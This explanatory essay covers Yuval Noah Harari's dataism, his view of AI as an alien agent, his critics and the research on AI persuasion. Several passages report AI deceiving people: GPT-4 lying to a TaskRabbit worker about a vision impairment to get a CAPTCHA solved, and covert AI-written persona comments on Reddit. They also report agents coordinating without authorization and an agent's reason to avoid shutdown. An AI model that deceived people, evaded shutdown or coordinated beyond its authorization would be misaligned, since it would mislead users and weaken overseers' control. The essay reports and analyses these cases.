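# Yuval Noah Harari on dataism and AI as an alien intelligence

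## Who Harari is and what he means by dataism

Yuval Noah Harari (born 1976) is an Israeli historian whose books have made him one of the most widely read writers on artificial intelligence (AI). He started in medieval and military history, and his Oxford doctorate, finished in 2002, was on the memoirs of Renaissance soldiers. History News Network's *Yuval Noah Harari's History of Everyone, Ever* recounts that in 2008 he began turning twenty undergraduate lectures at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem into the twenty chapters of *Sapiens*, a history of the human species. The book came out in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014. *Homo Deus*, about the future, followed in English in 2016, and *Nexus*, a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI, in 2024. According to the publisher's biography in *Nexus*, his books have sold more than 50 million copies in 65 languages.

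*Homo Deus* made the word "dataism" famous. Harari uses it for a worldview whose followers think that the universe consists of data flows and that a thing's worth is its contribution to processing data. His account relies on two ideas that run through all his work.

### Stories people share, and minds that feel nothing

A shared fiction is something that exists because many people believe the same story about it, such as money, a nation or a legal right. A banknote buys bread because the baker expects the next person to accept it too. Harari holds that humans can organise in large numbers because of such stories. In Noema's *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'*, an interview about *Homo Deus*, he said he preferred the word "fiction" to "abstraction" because most people think in stories, and the best stories are concrete, such as one about an angry old man in the sky who punishes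 wrongdoing. He added that the most effective story tends to prevail in history, and that it is often not the true one.

The other idea is a distinction between intelligence, the ability to solve problems, and consciousness, the ability to feel things such as pain or joy. The two come together in animals, but Harari thinks computers are separating them, since a program can diagnose a disease without feeling anything about the patient. His worry about AI therefore never depended on machines becoming conscious. *A Big History of the Future*, Hesketh's review of *Homo Deus*, describes the book's forecast as one in which non-conscious but highly intelligent algorithms dominate a "useless class" of humans. Harari means people with no military or economic use, and so no political power.

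### The dataist argument

The argument's first premise is that organisms are biochemical algorithms, where an algorithm is a series of steps that turns inputs into a result. On this view, fear is the output of a calculation about danger that natural selection has tuned. In *The Religion of Data*, an excerpt from the book's eleventh chapter, Harari says that biologists came to see organisms this way in the 150 years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He concludes that the algorithms that make up a person decide "either deterministically or randomly—but not freely" (quoted in Erraticus, 2021).

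Meanwhile, in the eighty years since Alan Turing described his abstract computing machine, computer scientists have learned to build electronic algorithms. Dataists point out that the same mathematical laws apply to biochemical and electronic algorithms, and expect the electronic ones to decipher the biochemical ones and then outperform them. proto.life's *The Misguided Pessimism of Homo Deus* (2017) singles out the claim behind this expectation, that there is "no reason to think" organic algorithms can do things that non-organic ones will never match. Shared laws remove one possible barrier, but they don't establish whether or when engineers will overcome the others. AlphaGo gave Harari an example: the Google program beat the world champion at the board game Go in the year the English edition of *Homo Deus* appeared. He told Jiménez Barca (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari*, that it won by inventing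 a new way to play.

Harari moves from organisms to societies. He writes that where a layperson sees peasants growing wheat and customers buying bread, experts see a mechanism that gathers data about desires and abilities and turns it into decisions. On this view, capitalism and communism both process data, but capitalism spreads the work among many buyers and sellers while communism sends all the data to a central committee. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, Harari says capitalism won the Cold War because distributed processing works better than centralised processing, "at least in periods of accelerating technological change." He told National Geographic (2018) much the same about democracies and dictatorships, and tied the dictators' inefficiency to "the technological realities of the 20th century." Both qualifiers tie the advantage to the technology of the time, so it can disappear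 when the technology changes.

The argument then moves from description to a value judgement. If everything processes data, then processing data is what everything is for, and the more freely information flows the better. *King Lear* and the flu virus become two patterns of data flow that can be analysed with the same tools. People used to distil data into information, then knowledge, then wisdom, but dataists think the human brain can no longer handle the flow of data and want to hand the work to machines. Their first commandment, which Chace's *Week Three* quotes from the book, is to maximise data flow by connecting to more media and producing and consuming more information. The end point is a cosmic data-processing system that humans merge with.

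That commandment does not follow from any fact about biology. A person could accept every earlier step and still care only about pain and joy. Chace, who otherwise admires the book's boldness, also objects here. He cannot see how mere data, distinguished only by quantity and complexity, could become sovereign over anything, and he suggests that Harari should have put consciousness in its place.

The last step concerns authority, which Harari (2017) explained most fully in *Homo Deus*, a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York. In the Middle Ages, people asked God or a priest whom to obey and how to live. Humanists moved authority to human feelings, so that voters decide who governs and customers decide what makes a good car. Now, he said, authority is moving to the cloud services of Google and Amazon. Amazon already recommends books based on a customer's past choices, and its Kindle reader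 records which pages people read slowly and where they give up. With face recognition, the company could also learn when a reader laughs. With sensors on the body, which Harari expected to be possible in five to ten years, it could learn how each sentence affects the reader's blood pressure. A company that knew this much could advise people on whom to marry or vote for. Its algorithm would only have to be better than the average person, "which is not so very difficult." People would hand over authority to it as drivers already have to Google Maps, after following their own instincts into a traffic jam. In the abstract of a Cambridge lecture, *The Rise of Data Religion*, Harari (2016) wrote that elections and free markets would become as obsolete as rain dances.

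*Homo Deus* illustrates dataism by comparing humans with chickens. Paraphrasing the dataists, Harari says humans are superior to chickens because they absorb more data and process it with better algorithms. By the same standard, a system that absorbed more data than a human and processed it more efficiently would be superior to humans. The comparison has force because most readers already rank humans above chickens, and to reject the conclusion about the system they need some other ground for that ranking. They could appeal to feeling, since the new system may feel nothing, but chickens presumably feel too, so this defence would also raise the status of chickens. Harari, who urges his readers to give up meat, would probably accept that. Dataists reply that human experience is an outdated algorithm, which was state of the art on the savannah 70,000 years ago, and they compare humans to horses,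 which nobody upgraded when the car arrived.

Harari describes a rival creed in the same book, techno-humanism. Its followers agree that *Homo sapiens* has run its course, but they want to use technology to create a superior human, the *Homo deus* of the title, and to keep human will as the highest authority. He thinks this plan defeats itself, because people who can redesign their desires can't rely on those desires to settle what they ought to do, since they could have made themselves want something else. Dataists avoid the problem by rejecting the authority of human will, so he considers dataism the bolder religion.

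### Where the word came from

Harari did not coin the term. David Brooks, a columnist at *The New York Times*, wrote in February 2013 that "data-ism" was "the rising philosophy of the day." He meant the assumptions that people should measure whatever they can, that data filters out emotion and ideology, and that it may even foretell the future. Brooks was sceptical, though he granted that data is good at exposing false intuitions, such as the belief that basketball players have hot streaks. The unease is much older than the term, and Infostory's *Data-ism and Data Mania, 2013 and 1971* (2013) compares his column with a 1971 complaint about "data mania." In 2015 Steve Lohr, a technology reporter at the *Times*, published the book *Data-ism*. According to a Publishers Weekly review, also titled *Data-ism*, the book begins in an intensive-care unit where twenty beds generate an estimated 160,000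 data points a second, far more than the staff can take in.

Brooks and Lohr were writing about how people make decisions. Harari's version of dataism is much broader and includes a theory of what the universe consists of and a scale of value.

### How much of it Harari believes

It is hard to tell whether Harari himself accepts dataism. He writes about dataists in the third person, and told Noema that he was not calling dataism good. He thought there was "a good chance" that the superior wisdom of algorithms would turn out to be a myth that people would still believe and act on. That would make dataism a shared fiction, like the religions before it. He ends *Homo Deus* with three questions. Public Discourse (2018), which found the ending confusing, quotes the first, on whether organisms are "really just algorithms" and life "really just data processing."

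Yet Harari also writes that dataism "has already conquered most of the scientific establishment," and tells readers who dislike the idea of organisms as algorithms that it is "current scientific dogma." The Sociable's *How to hack a human 101* (2018) reports that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2018 he presented "organisms are algorithms," in his own voice, as the biggest insight of the modern life sciences. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus*, he recalled in the book's prologue having argued in *Homo Deus* that "the real hero of history has always been information."

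These statements are consistent if one separates dataism's premises from its value judgement. Harari promotes the premise about organisms as settled science and uses the premise about societies as a working tool. He leaves the value judgement to the dataists, and by 2024 he was arguing against the belief that more information brings truth. So he can fairly decline to defend the worship of data, but he does have to defend the premise about organisms.

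### Narayanan's objections

In 2022, the neuroscientist and evolutionary biologist Darshana Narayanan criticized Harari's biology in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari*, published in Current Affairs. She calls him a "science populist," a gifted storyteller who leaves out doubt, and she is concerned because his audience is influential. Barack Obama recommended *Sapiens*, and Mark Zuckerberg has asked Harari questions about technology. Some of her corrections are small, such as that chimpanzees don't fight cheetahs, as Harari writes, because the two live in different parts of Africa. Others are more serious. Harari says monkeys have languages, but Narayanan, who spent ten years studying marmoset calls, says language is unique to humans. He also asks why engineers who can make voles monogamous should not make humans faithful, and she replies that genes do not work alone. For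 example, low activity of the gene MAO-A is linked to violence, but children who have it very often thrive in loving homes.

Her simplest point about dataism is that Harari's footnote for the claim about the scientific establishment cites four books, and three of their authors are a music publicist, a trend forecaster and a magazine publisher. She adds that he credits neither Brooks nor Lohr. Progress in AI cannot make the footnote better evidence, because the claim was about what scientists believed in 2016, and four popular books could not have established that even if all four had been right about the future.

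Narayanan argues that species can't be ranked on a single scale with humans above chickens. Chickens absorb visual data better than humans do because their eyes have extra cone cells for violet and some ultraviolet light, and further receptors that help them track motion. Her main argument is that a brain sits in a body, and the body in a world that it alters. A beaver's dam makes a lake, and every creature nearby, including the beaver's descendants, then evolves around that lake. Biologists call this niche construction. Humans do more of it than any other species, and Narayanan concludes that they are not "mere algorithms" and that no algorithm will reliably predict whom they will love or how they will do in a job.

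If she meant that intelligence needs a body, developments since 2022 count against her, because AI systems without bodies now do specialist work in programming and mathematics. But her main claim was about what living things are, and success at a task is poor evidence about that. A pocket calculator does sums better than a clerk, but that doesn't show that the clerk is a calculator. Niche construction doesn't settle the question either, since a dataist could describe a beaver as an algorithm whose output is a dam. Her doubt about prediction holds up best. People keep changing the conditions they live in, so records of their past behaviour become outdated, and a model's ability to prove theorems doesn't mean it can predict who will be happily married in ten years.

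The same goes for Harari's biometric sensors. Narayanan objects that a racing heart may mean an old enemy, a new lover or too much coffee, and cites the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who finds that facial movements carry no fixed emotional meaning. Better AI does not make a pulse less ambiguous, but it has added context, because people now describe their troubles to chatbots in plain words that reveal far more than a wristband does. This seems to strengthen Harari's conclusion that companies could come to know their customers intimately, though he did not foresee this way of doing so.

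In *Homo Deus*, Harari thought major epidemics would probably endanger humankind in future only if people created them "in the service of some ruthless ideology." Nobody released Covid-19 for an ideology, wherever the virus came from, yet when Narayanan wrote it had killed more than 6 million people by official counts and perhaps 12 to 22 million in all.

Harari's general defence is that he describes possibilities. "What I've outlined in this talk are not forecasts," he told his Carnegie Council audience, and he pointed to North and South Korea, which had the same electricity but used it very differently. The defence works for dataism, which he offers as one path that people can still refuse. It does not cover his statements about epidemics, because there he said what was likely. He also departed from it in the questions after the same talk, when he said that AI would change the job market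 fundamentally and called this "a prediction I'm willing to stand behind."

Narayanan also made predictions, and later developments in AI have weakened these more than the rest of her critique. She dismissed Elon Musk's 2020 remark that AI would be vastly smarter than humans within five years, and quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who called algorithms with cognitive autonomy "stuff of science fiction" for the foreseeable future. Her forecast is still literally correct, since Musk's five years passed without his prediction coming true and algorithms have not taken all the jobs. But companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long pieces of work with little supervision, and her charge that Harari was promoting "a false crisis" depended on such systems remaining far off.

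## Why Harari calls AI an alien agent, and who disputes it

In *Homo Deus*, Harari worried about algorithms that could read people. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he began to worry about their ability to write. In March 2023 he published an essay in *The New York Times* with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology. According to *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'* (Mollman, 2023), they argued that AI had mastered language and could therefore "hack and manipulate the operating system of civilization." Five weeks later *The Economist* published the better-known version, Harari's *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system* (2023).

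### An argument about language

Harari compares language to a computer's operating system, the software every other program relies on, because large societies run on shared fictions that people make out of words. Human rights "aren't inscribed in our DNA," he writes; people created them by telling stories and writing laws, as they created gods by inventing myths and scriptures. Money is also a shared fiction, and more than 90% of it is only information on computers. He argues that a non-human intelligence can now produce language too, and may soon tell stories and draft laws better than the average person, so AI can reshape civilisation without robots or feelings. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* calls this argument more sophisticated than "the usual Luddite scare."

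Harari thought AI's influence would be strongest where people became attached to it. His example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and lost his job. Harari saw no sign that LaMDA felt anything, but Lemoine was attached to it, and Harari asked what else such an attachment might lead people to do. Google replied that hundreds of its staff had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had reached Lemoine's conclusion. This suggests that any one user is unlikely to react as Lemoine did, but a product with hundreds of millions of users could still have many who do.

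The essay's largest claim is that the human-dominated part of history may be ending. Harari describes history as the interaction between biology, such as the need for food and sex, and culture, such as religions and laws. Printing presses and radios spread human ideas, whereas AI can produce new ones. He expects AI to imitate human culture at first and then move further from it every year.

The argument is weakest where it moves from producing words to producing belief. Most stories never become shared fictions, however well someone tells them, and those that do usually have institutional support. A baker accepts a banknote partly because courts and tax offices accept it. Harari mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff as people who were better at telling stories than at creating value. All three deceived investors for years but eventually went to prison.

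The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) pressed this objection in a thread about the *New York Times* essay. He argued that a speaker can't manipulate people without seeing how the words affect them. Donald Trump could watch his crowds and see how they acted afterwards, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, got no feedback on whether a conversation had changed what a user did. He also thought it was a leap to go from chess, where the rules define winning, to art, politics or religion, which have no such definition. Still, he thought AI might well flood the world with cultural products, and he loved the essay's passages on social media.

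### Everything made of words

By January 2026 Harari was making a stronger claim, telling the World Economic Forum in Davos that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI," including law, books and religion. The transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) also records his argument that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already thinks better than many people. He suggested that people who call AI glorified autocomplete watch their own minds and try to say where the next word comes from. He thought humans might keep a place through feelings and wisdom that words can't express, since, he said, there is "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything."

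The moderator, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, was not convinced. She said that people still admire the sprinter Usain Bolt although machines can go faster, and that she would value a book by Harari more than one by an AI. Harari asked which financial adviser she would follow, a woman with a life story or an AI with no life story but better advice. Each picked an example that suits their case, since people want investment advice for its results but often read a memoir or listen to a sermon because of the person behind it.

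Law and religion also depend on who has the authority to speak. An AI might draft a better judgment than a judge, but the draft binds nobody until a court adopts it. Harari's main religious example was Judaism, which he said gives ultimate authority to words in books rather than to humans, so an AI that had read every Jewish book would become the greatest expert. But in a well-known story in the Talmud, a heavenly voice takes one rabbi's side in a legal dispute, and the majority overrule it because the law "is not in heaven." The rabbis had a divine expert and still kept the decision for themselves. It is fair to worry that people will stop doing so when the expert is cheap and always available, but they would be choosing to give the authority away.

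### Tools and agents

Harari says AI is different because it is an "agent," something that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. A knife can cut salad or kill someone, but the person holding it decides which. He told Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that people also decide what to print on a press and which cities to bomb, whereas an AI can start to make such decisions itself. In his interview with Jiménez Barca, he imagined an AI weapon on a drone that chose which building to hit and could also invent a weapon nobody had thought of.

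Harari reads AI as "alien intelligence." He means that it is not organic and makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from humans, not that it comes from space. His standard example is AlphaGo's 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. Commentators first suspected that the program's move 37 in the second game was a mistake, but it went on to win. Professional players have since studied such moves and adopted some of them, so people can learn strategies that are alien in origin.

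"Alien" fits AlphaGo better than it fits a chatbot, which learns from vast amounts of human writing. The word is also hard to reconcile with Harari's other statements. In *Homo Deus* he promoted the idea that organisms are algorithms, and at Davos he suggested that the mind may find its next word much as a language model does. If so, minds and language models differ less than "fundamentally different" implies. Giansiracusa thought the word weakened an important point by adding hype.

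In *Nexus*, Harari adds a more troubling example, which the Social Science Research Council highlights in its summary of the book. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it let a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the model could act on its own. One task involved a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit for help, and the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

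Humans did more in this test than most retellings suggest. A researcher set the task and, because the model had no working web browser, opened pages, clicked and typed as the model directed. The researchers also prompted the model to reason out loud, which is how they know it had concluded that it should not reveal it was a robot. The model came up with the lie. The testers judged the version they had ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without help. The test was therefore good evidence that a model could use deception to reach a goal, but poor evidence that it could act autonomously.

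By late 2026 companies had automated the researcher's part and were selling personal agents that send email and buy things for users. Such an agent registers whether an email gets an answer and whether a purchase goes through, so it has some of the feedback that Giansiracusa found missing in GPT-4. In August 2026 METR, an evaluator that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's testing team, found that AI agents had coordinated in ways nobody had authorized.

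So AI does act, in the sense that it selects and carries out steps that nobody specified. In all of Harari's examples, though, people supplied the goal. Google's engineers wanted AlphaGo to win, and the testers wanted GPT-4 to get past the CAPTCHA. Harari accepts this in *Nexus* and replies that the systems had considerable freedom in how they reached the goal. That freedom is enough to distinguish them from a knife. But he also told Gardels that a system whose behaviour people can fully anticipate is not AI, and unpredictability is a poor test of agency because a roulette wheel is unpredictable too.

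### Language without understanding

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), object to describing AI systems as minds at all. On their view, a chatbot produces likely sequences of words, and the reader supplies the meaning. Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the idea in 2020 with an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers one speaker in the other's place. This works for small talk, but when that speaker is attacked by a bear and asks how to build a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't send anything useful because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

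Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the point back to ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. When a user typed "You hate me," it could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping pronouns and adding a stock phrase. Weizenbaum had it imitate a psychotherapist, who can keep a conversation going while knowing almost nothing about the world. In Bender's view, ELIZA had already shown that a machine can simulate conversation without having anything to communicate.

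She also thinks that "AI" has been a marketing term since John McCarthy and his colleagues used it in a funding proposal in the 1950s. The term covers protein-folding programs, Go players, recommendation systems and text generators, and the shared name makes separate products look like one thing that can learn anything. This counts against Harari, who treats Facebook's feed, AlphaGo and GPT-4 as stages in one creature's growth. He told Gardels that ChatGPT was an amoeba and that people might meet the AI equivalent of a *Tyrannosaurus rex* by 2040 or 2050. An amoeba is the same kind of thing as its descendants, but a feed-ranking system and a chatbot are different products that do different jobs.

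Advances in AI have weakened part of this case. The octopus was supposed to fail at unfamiliar problems that mattered, but current systems solve many such problems in programming and mathematics. A single model now also translates, writes code and describes pictures, so the separate products have partly merged. One can still argue that the machine doesn't understand what a bear is, and Harari might not object, since he too separates intelligence from feeling. His argument depends only on AI's effect on people, which doesn't require AI to understand anything.

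Bender and Hanna's warning does apply to Harari's language. At Davos he said that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive." An agent with a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then finish the task. That may make it dangerous even without a will to live, but listeners who hear "will" may imagine the feelings that Harari says there is no evidence for.

### Facebook in Myanmar

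The dispute over responsibility is clearest in Myanmar. In 2017 the country's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Facebook was Myanmar's main source of online news, and in 2016 and 2017 it carried many posts that called the Rohingya terrorists and vermin.

Harari treats this as an early disaster caused by a non-human agent. Facebook's managers set an algorithm to increase engagement, the time and attention users give the site. By trying out different posts on millions of people, the algorithm found that outrage held their attention, so it showed them more outrage. "Nobody instructed the AIs to spread hatred and outrage," he told Gardels, adding that Mark Zuckerberg had not intended it. In *Nexus* he argues that even if the algorithms carried only 1 percent of the blame, this was the first ethnic cleansing campaign partly the fault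 of decisions by a non-human intelligence.

AI-ethics critics object that this makes the managers look like bystanders. Ball (2024), in *Is now the most exciting point in human history?*, points out that people at Facebook decided not to change the recommendation system or hire enough moderators for Myanmar. He adds that experts generally give Facebook a smaller part in the massacres than Harari does. Activists and researchers had warned the company for years. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 spoke Burmese. Humans also wrote the posts, including members of the military, who ran a covert propaganda operation on the site, according to *The New York Times*.

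Harari's defence is that the result was unanticipated. That may excuse the managers for the first months, but not after someone had told them what was happening. Saying that the algorithm chose hate is also misleading, because it ranked posts by the reactions it predicted, which requires no concept of hatred. The managers who read the warnings did know what the posts meant.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent company Meta, told Harari in a 2023 debate that the company had since rebuilt the ranking system. That helps the critics more than it helps Facebook, because it shows that managers could change the system when they wanted to. But the problem continued after a major redesign in 2018. Documents that *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021 show that Facebook's own researchers found that the new system rewarded angry posts, and that Zuckerberg resisted some of the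 fixes they proposed. The system had again surprised its designers, as Harari would expect, but Zuckerberg decided how much to do about it.

Narayanan also makes an economic argument against Harari. She draws on Shoshana Zuboff, whose term "surveillance capitalism" describes businesses that collect data on people's behaviour, use it to predict what they will do and sell the predictions. On this account, hateful posts spread because attention earns advertising money, and talk of all-powerful algorithms distracts from the companies that profit. Giansiracusa makes a similar point about alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. He expects chatbots to be well aligned with the profits of the companies that sell them, and thinks the real question is who benefits. He called the hype in the *New York Times* essay "free advertising" for companies that are already too powerful.

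Some reviewers found capitalism almost absent from *Nexus*, which covers churches, states and bureaucracies at length. Technology executives have been among Harari's admirers. Immerwahr (2024), in *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision*, recalls that when Jeff Bezos testified to Congress by video in 2020, two of the six books on a shelf behind him were Harari's. Their admiration doesn't make Harari wrong, but executives would probably not enjoy a book so much if it blamed them.

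In 2026 Harari blamed technology companies more directly. According to the headline of Abe's interview, *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia* (2026), he said that compassion, empathy and democracy are irrelevant to the big technology companies. According to the introduction to Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* ("When capitalism and humanity part," 2026), he explains why he fears American technology companies more than killer robots. He also told *The Economist* that it was irresponsible to call an AI takeover inevitable. In the Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he mocks Elon Musk for presenting himself as merely the richest man in the world, who heads one of its largest AI companies and can do nothing about the takeover.

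This answers the charge that he ignores the companies, though not the charge that he ignored them in *Nexus*. It also fits his claim about agents better than either side tends to admit. A dog decides for itself whether to bite, but its owner is still liable, especially if the neighbours have complained. At Davos Harari told the half-legendary story of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies and lost the country to them. Vortigern was responsible for bringing them in, even though they acted for themselves.

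### Chickens and humans

In October 2026 Harari gave a broader reason to doubt that people can stay in charge. "There is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one," he told the journalist Maria Ressa in a conversation printed in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He said this was true of both history and evolution. Chickens don't control humans, he said, and the gap between humans and AI would probably be at least as big as the gap between chickens and humans.

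This is false as a universal claim. One kind of fungus, which has no brain, infects ants and makes them climb a plant and clamp on to it, which benefits the fungus and kills the ant. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who shares many of Harari's fears, cites babies, who get their mothers to do a great deal for them. Harari himself told Gardels that nuclear physicists usually take their orders from experts in ideology. This may be another exception, since the ideologues are not always more intelligent than the physicists.

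None of these cases is very comforting. The fungus controls one behaviour of one kind of host, and took a very long time to evolve. Babies succeed because evolution gave mothers a strong desire to care for them, and nobody yet knows how to give an AI a reliable equivalent. Physicists obey because the state can pay them or lock them up, but an AI has no such needs or fears unless its makers build them in. Still, in each case control depends on what the more intelligent party wants and on the system it lives in. Harari made much the same point to Gardels when he said that a brilliant lawyer would be helpless on the savannah and is powerful only inside a legal system.

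The comparison with chickens also leaves out that chickens did not design humans and could not influence what humans wanted, test them or keep them away. People have the chance to do these things with AI, and Harari told Ressa that "right now, we are still in control."

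## What Nexus says AI does to democracy, and the optimists' answer

Harari's fear that people may soon lose control of AI depends on a theory of information he set out in *Nexus*. The book opens with the fables of Phaethon, who insists on driving the sun god's chariot and scorches the earth, and Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Harari rejects the lesson that one person's hubris causes such disasters, because he thinks human power always comes from cooperation among large numbers of people. When societies misuse that power, he blames their information networks. These networks, which include churches, states and social media platforms, are made up of people, documents and machines that exchange information. "If you give good people bad information, they make bad decisions," he says in Big Think's *Why advanced societies fall for mass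 delusion*.

### Information, truth and order

Harari calls the belief that more information leads to truth, and truth to both power and wisdom, the "naive view." In his example, reproduced in *Select Quotes from Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus* (2025), the naive view holds that racists are people who don't know the facts of biology and history, and that in a free market of information the truth will eventually reach them. Bill Gates, who used to think that more information was always good, wrote in a blurb for *Nexus*, "I would basically say he's right and I was wrong."

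Harari argues instead that information mainly connects people. Astrology predicts nothing, but for thousands of years it has helped couples choose wedding days and rulers decide when to go to war. Music can make a crowd march in step, though it is neither true nor false.

A powerful network needs some truth, but it also needs order. In the Big Think talk, Harari explains this with the atom bomb. The bomb won't explode if its designers get the physics wrong, but they also need miners to dig uranium and farmers to feed everyone. A religion, an ideology or a belief in money can persuade these people to help, but an equation can't. Truth and order often conflict, because facts that weaken a shared story also weaken the order built on it. *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, a summary of the book, notes that Nazism and Stalinism were among the strongest information networks in history even though they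 were delusional.

Printing is Harari's main historical example. People often credit the press with the scientific revolution, but it also spread the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), a manual that the German inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published in the 1480s. According to Shortform, Kramer claimed that witches belonged to a satanic conspiracy to destroy humanity, and falsely presented this as the Catholic Church's position. The witch hunts that followed killed tens of thousands of people. Kramer's book went through many editions, while Copernicus's 1543 book on the motion of the earth did not sell out its first printing of a few hundred copies.

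Research on the witch hunts partly supports Harari. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Wang, 2024) studied 553 cities between 1400 and 1679 and found that trials increased after new editions of the *Malleus* appeared, and that cities copied their neighbours. But in *Witch Trials* (2018), the economists Leeson and Russ argue that Catholic and Protestant churches prosecuted witches to compete for followers, so the hunts were worst where the two were rivals. Churches may have taken the idea from print and acted on it because they were competing for followers.

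The sales of Copernicus's book are weaker evidence, because a book can sell badly and still change science if the right people read it. The historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich tracked down about 600 surviving copies of the first two editions and found many full of notes by leading astronomers.

Dataism measures a thing's worth by its contribution to data processing, and by that standard it is hard to say what was wrong with Kramer's bestseller. *Nexus* instead judges a network by whether it can detect its own errors.

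### How institutions correct themselves

A self-correcting mechanism is an institution's built-in way of finding and admitting its own errors. Harari compares it to a child learning to walk, who falls over and tries something else. Elections let voters say they made a mistake last time, but Russia has no mechanism that can correct Vladimir Putin. Science rewards people who expose their colleagues' errors, while a church that claims to be infallible can't reward anyone for proving it wrong. In 1982 Dan Shechtman reported a type of crystal that chemists thought impossible. His research group asked him to leave, but he won the Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2011.

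Harari also compares the Ten Commandments with the US Constitution. Both accepted slavery, but only the Constitution included an amendment procedure, which Americans used to abolish slavery in 1865.

The blog post *The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4* agrees that self-correction is better than the alternative, but argues that Harari overestimates how quickly and how well it works. His constitutional example supports this, because Americans passed the amendment 76 years after the Constitution took effect, and only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Science can be slow too. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology experiments in 2015, 36% of the repeats gave statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the originals, though psychologists did discover this themselves. If the critics are right about the delay, Harari has more reason to worry about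 AI, because AI changes faster than courts, journals and voters usually react.

### Machines in the conversation

Harari made his central forecast about democracy in his 2023 debate with Yann LeCun, which Grallet and Pons (2023) recorded for the French magazine *Le Point* in *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence*. Harari said that democracy is a conversation between people, and that it can be hijacked by whoever controls machines that talk better than people do. Social media companies had competed for attention, and he expected AI companies to compete for intimacy, which is more powerful. He imagined an assistant that earns its user's trust by serving them well 95% of the time, but occasionally nudges their politics in the direction its owners want.

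Machines can now join the conversation unnoticed. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once and then say which was which. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character. In another experiment, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some comments came from invented characters, including a rape survivor. A draft paper reported that the comments changed minds several times as often as human ones, but the researchers dropped plans to publish after the forum's moderators protested.

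Larger experiments with consenting participants show how persuasive such systems can be. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more so. Adapting the argument to the individual added little. The models persuaded people mostly by packing their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

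*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, around four times the effect of video ads in earlier elections. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects were about 10 points.

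So Harari was right that machines can change political views by talking to people. He expected this to take a trusted companion, but an unfamiliar chatbot had most of that effect by presenting a long list of claims. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on a relationship that lasts for months. The participants had also agreed to talk politics with a chatbot, which most voters don't do, and in a real campaign both sides can use one.

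The same ability can help people give up false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A version of GPT-4 then responded to that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. This counts against Harari's dismissal of the naive view, since these people did respond to facts that addressed their own reasons. But in a 2026 follow-up, Costello and colleagues told a model to argue for conspiracy theories, and it raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against them. The rise was much smaller when they told the model to use only accurate information.

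### Elections, companions and cults

In his 2023 *Economist* essay, Harari asked readers to imagine how AI tools that mass-produce fake news could affect the 2024 American presidential race. The effect was much smaller than he implied. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 AI fakes from elections around the world that year. Half had no deceptive purpose, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute counted 27 AI fakes that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections and found no sign that they had changed a result.

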